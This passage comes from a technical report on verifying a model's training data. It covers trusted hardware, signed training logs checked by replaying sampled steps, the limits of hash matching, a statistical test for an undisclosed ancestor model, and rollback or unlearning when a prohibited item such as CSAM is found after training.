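A trusted execution environment could connect all three steps without a computationally intensive proof. The training program would check each item against the custodian's encrypted list when loading it, and the hardware would sign a statement linking the program, the dataset's root and the final weights. The verifier would also have to check that the program had no other source of data.

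Suitable hardware exists. Asad and Grunseid describe an Nvidia system that encrypts the links between the processor and the graphics chips, and releases the keys for a protected session only after both have passed attestation. But the small slowdowns reported for running models may not hold for training. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns of substantial overhead, particularly for data-intensive training, because data moving in and out must be encrypted.

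Many older chips have no protected mode. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes keeping only the essential parts of private training on a protected processor, including the noise and the model's weights. Ordinary graphics chips do the heavy calculation, and the protected processor recomputes a random sample of their results.

The method in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) needs no special hardware. Its software writes a signed record of every training step, including a hash of the data and compressed fingerprints of the weights before and after. It replays a random share of the steps to check that the declared data and procedure produce the recorded change. A verifier can later ask whether a particular sample was or was not used. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, the method made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory.

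Replaying 1% of the steps detected undeclared data almost every time when there was enough of it to poison a model. A single item is harder to catch. If an undeclared item affects k steps and only a replay of one of them can expose it, the chance of detection is

1 − 0.99ᵏ.

The chance of catching an item is 1% if it was used in one training step, about 7% if it was used in seven and 95% if it was used in 300. Heavily repeated items, which models are most likely to memorize, are therefore much easier to catch than single copies.

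The signatures also depend on a program that runs on the developer's machine. Liu and Sharma obfuscate this program and assume that the developer cannot forge or alter it. This is adequate for an honest developer who wants a reliable log, and most prohibited items probably enter training by accident. It is a weaker basis for a certificate if the developer has something to hide.

### Limits of a perfect record

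Even a flawless proof that no hash matched would cover only the items on the hash list and the kind of match those hashes can detect. A sorted tree uses exact hashes, so a resized copy of a prohibited photograph or a prohibited report with one comma changed would pass as absent.

A developer could use perceptual hashes instead, but similar perceptual hashes need not be neighbors in numerical order. The binary hashes 0111 and 1111 differ in one digit, yet as numbers they are 7 and 15, so seven other hashes could fall between them. The developer would have to prove that every image's hash was far enough from every listed hash. For LAION-5B and the 16.2 million hashes used to clean it, that means about 8 × 10¹⁶ pairs, although a good index could rule out most of them quickly. The proof would show that the software found no match at the chosen threshold, but the software would still miss some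 altered copies.

Checking against a hash list misses prohibited items that are not on the list, but a commitment allows the developer to repeat the check whenever the list grows. The developer needs to keep only the hashes, which take up about 400 gigabytes for 12.7 billion entries of 32 bytes each. It should store both exact and perceptual hashes, because it cannot calculate one from the other after deleting the files.

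The record also has to begin before any training. If a developer starts from a downloaded model, even a perfect record of the fine-tuning doesn't show what the original model was trained on. Training on another model's outputs creates a similar gap. The developer can scan those outputs because they are in the new dataset, but an altered copy of something the other model memorized may not match any hash. Certifying the new model therefore requires certifying every model that contributed to it.

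### Testing for an undisclosed ancestor

A developer might conceal that it started from someone else's model, or might not know the full history of a model it acquired. The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues can detect that a model was built from another because models tend to give higher probabilities to texts from later in their training.

The tester needs the suspected ancestor's training texts and the order in which it saw them. The tester calculates the log-probability of each text under the model in question, then the rank correlation between these values and the training order:

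test statistic = ρ(log P(text), position in the ancestor's training).

If the ancestor's developer shuffled the texts at random, nothing should make an unrelated model favor the later ones, so the correlation should be close to zero. Random shuffling also gives an exact limit on false positives, whatever the texts contain.

Kuditipudi and colleagues ran the test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases, so the test detected at least 85% of them even at that strict threshold. If a model had a 10% chance of descending from a particular ancestor, a negative result from a test with 85% power would lower that chance to about 1.6%. Such a result is far more informative than a negative membership test for a single document.

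The main obstacle for a certifier is getting the training data. Each test checks for descent from one suspected ancestor and requires that model's training data in its original order, which few developers publish. Even if the tests against every open model were negative, the closed models would remain untested. A positive result shows descent but not what was inherited, so it only identifies whose training data to examine next.

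### When an item turns up after training

Suppose a hotline adds a photograph to its list and the developer finds a match in a finished model's training data. A good training record shows every step at which the model trained on the photograph. The developer can go back to a checkpoint from before the first one, remove the photograph and its near-duplicates from the remaining data, and resume training. This supports an unqualified claim that the new model never trained on the photograph.

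How much training the developer must repeat after rolling back depends on how early the item first appeared. If the model trained on it k times at random points, the first appearance comes on average after a fraction 1/(k + 1) of the run. The developer would therefore repeat an average of half the training for an item seen once, and 80% for an item seen four times. If the hotline identified 100 photographs at once, each seen once, the average would be about 99%. Rolling back therefore avoids much retraining only for a few rare items, and the heavily repeated items that most need removing require almost complete retraining.

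A developer could reduce the retraining needed to remove a known item by training on the least trusted data last, so that more checkpoints predate that data. But models memorize recent items more strongly, so any prohibited item that nobody discovered there would be more likely to remain extractable.

The alternative is *unlearning*, which changes the finished weights to remove an item's influence. Suliman and colleagues describe exact unlearning as retraining from scratch without the item. Approximate methods try to get the same result with much less computation, for example by training the model to give the item a lower probability. The direct test of success would be to compare the result with a model retrained without the item, but that requires the retraining the method was meant to avoid.

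Without that comparison, the developer has to rely on membership and extraction tests, which can miss memorized content that remains. Unlearning may also make the item harder to elicit without removing it. Since fine-tuning can make a model output memorized text again, a certifier should retest an unlearned model after further training, especially if the developer plans to release the weights.

A model may still retain an item even if the developer proves that it ran the unlearning procedure correctly. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes a protocol in which the developer proves that it applied the declared unlearning update, that the deleted record is no longer in the dataset, and that later rounds of training do not add it back. The last guarantee is useful to a developer who keeps scraping the web. But if the declared update is an approximate method, the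 proof does not show that the update removed the item from the weights.

The law also generally bars developers from using most unlearning methods on CSAM, because these methods run the item through the model and adjust the weights in response, which is a form of training on it. A developer can instead roll back to an earlier checkpoint using only the item's hash and the training record.
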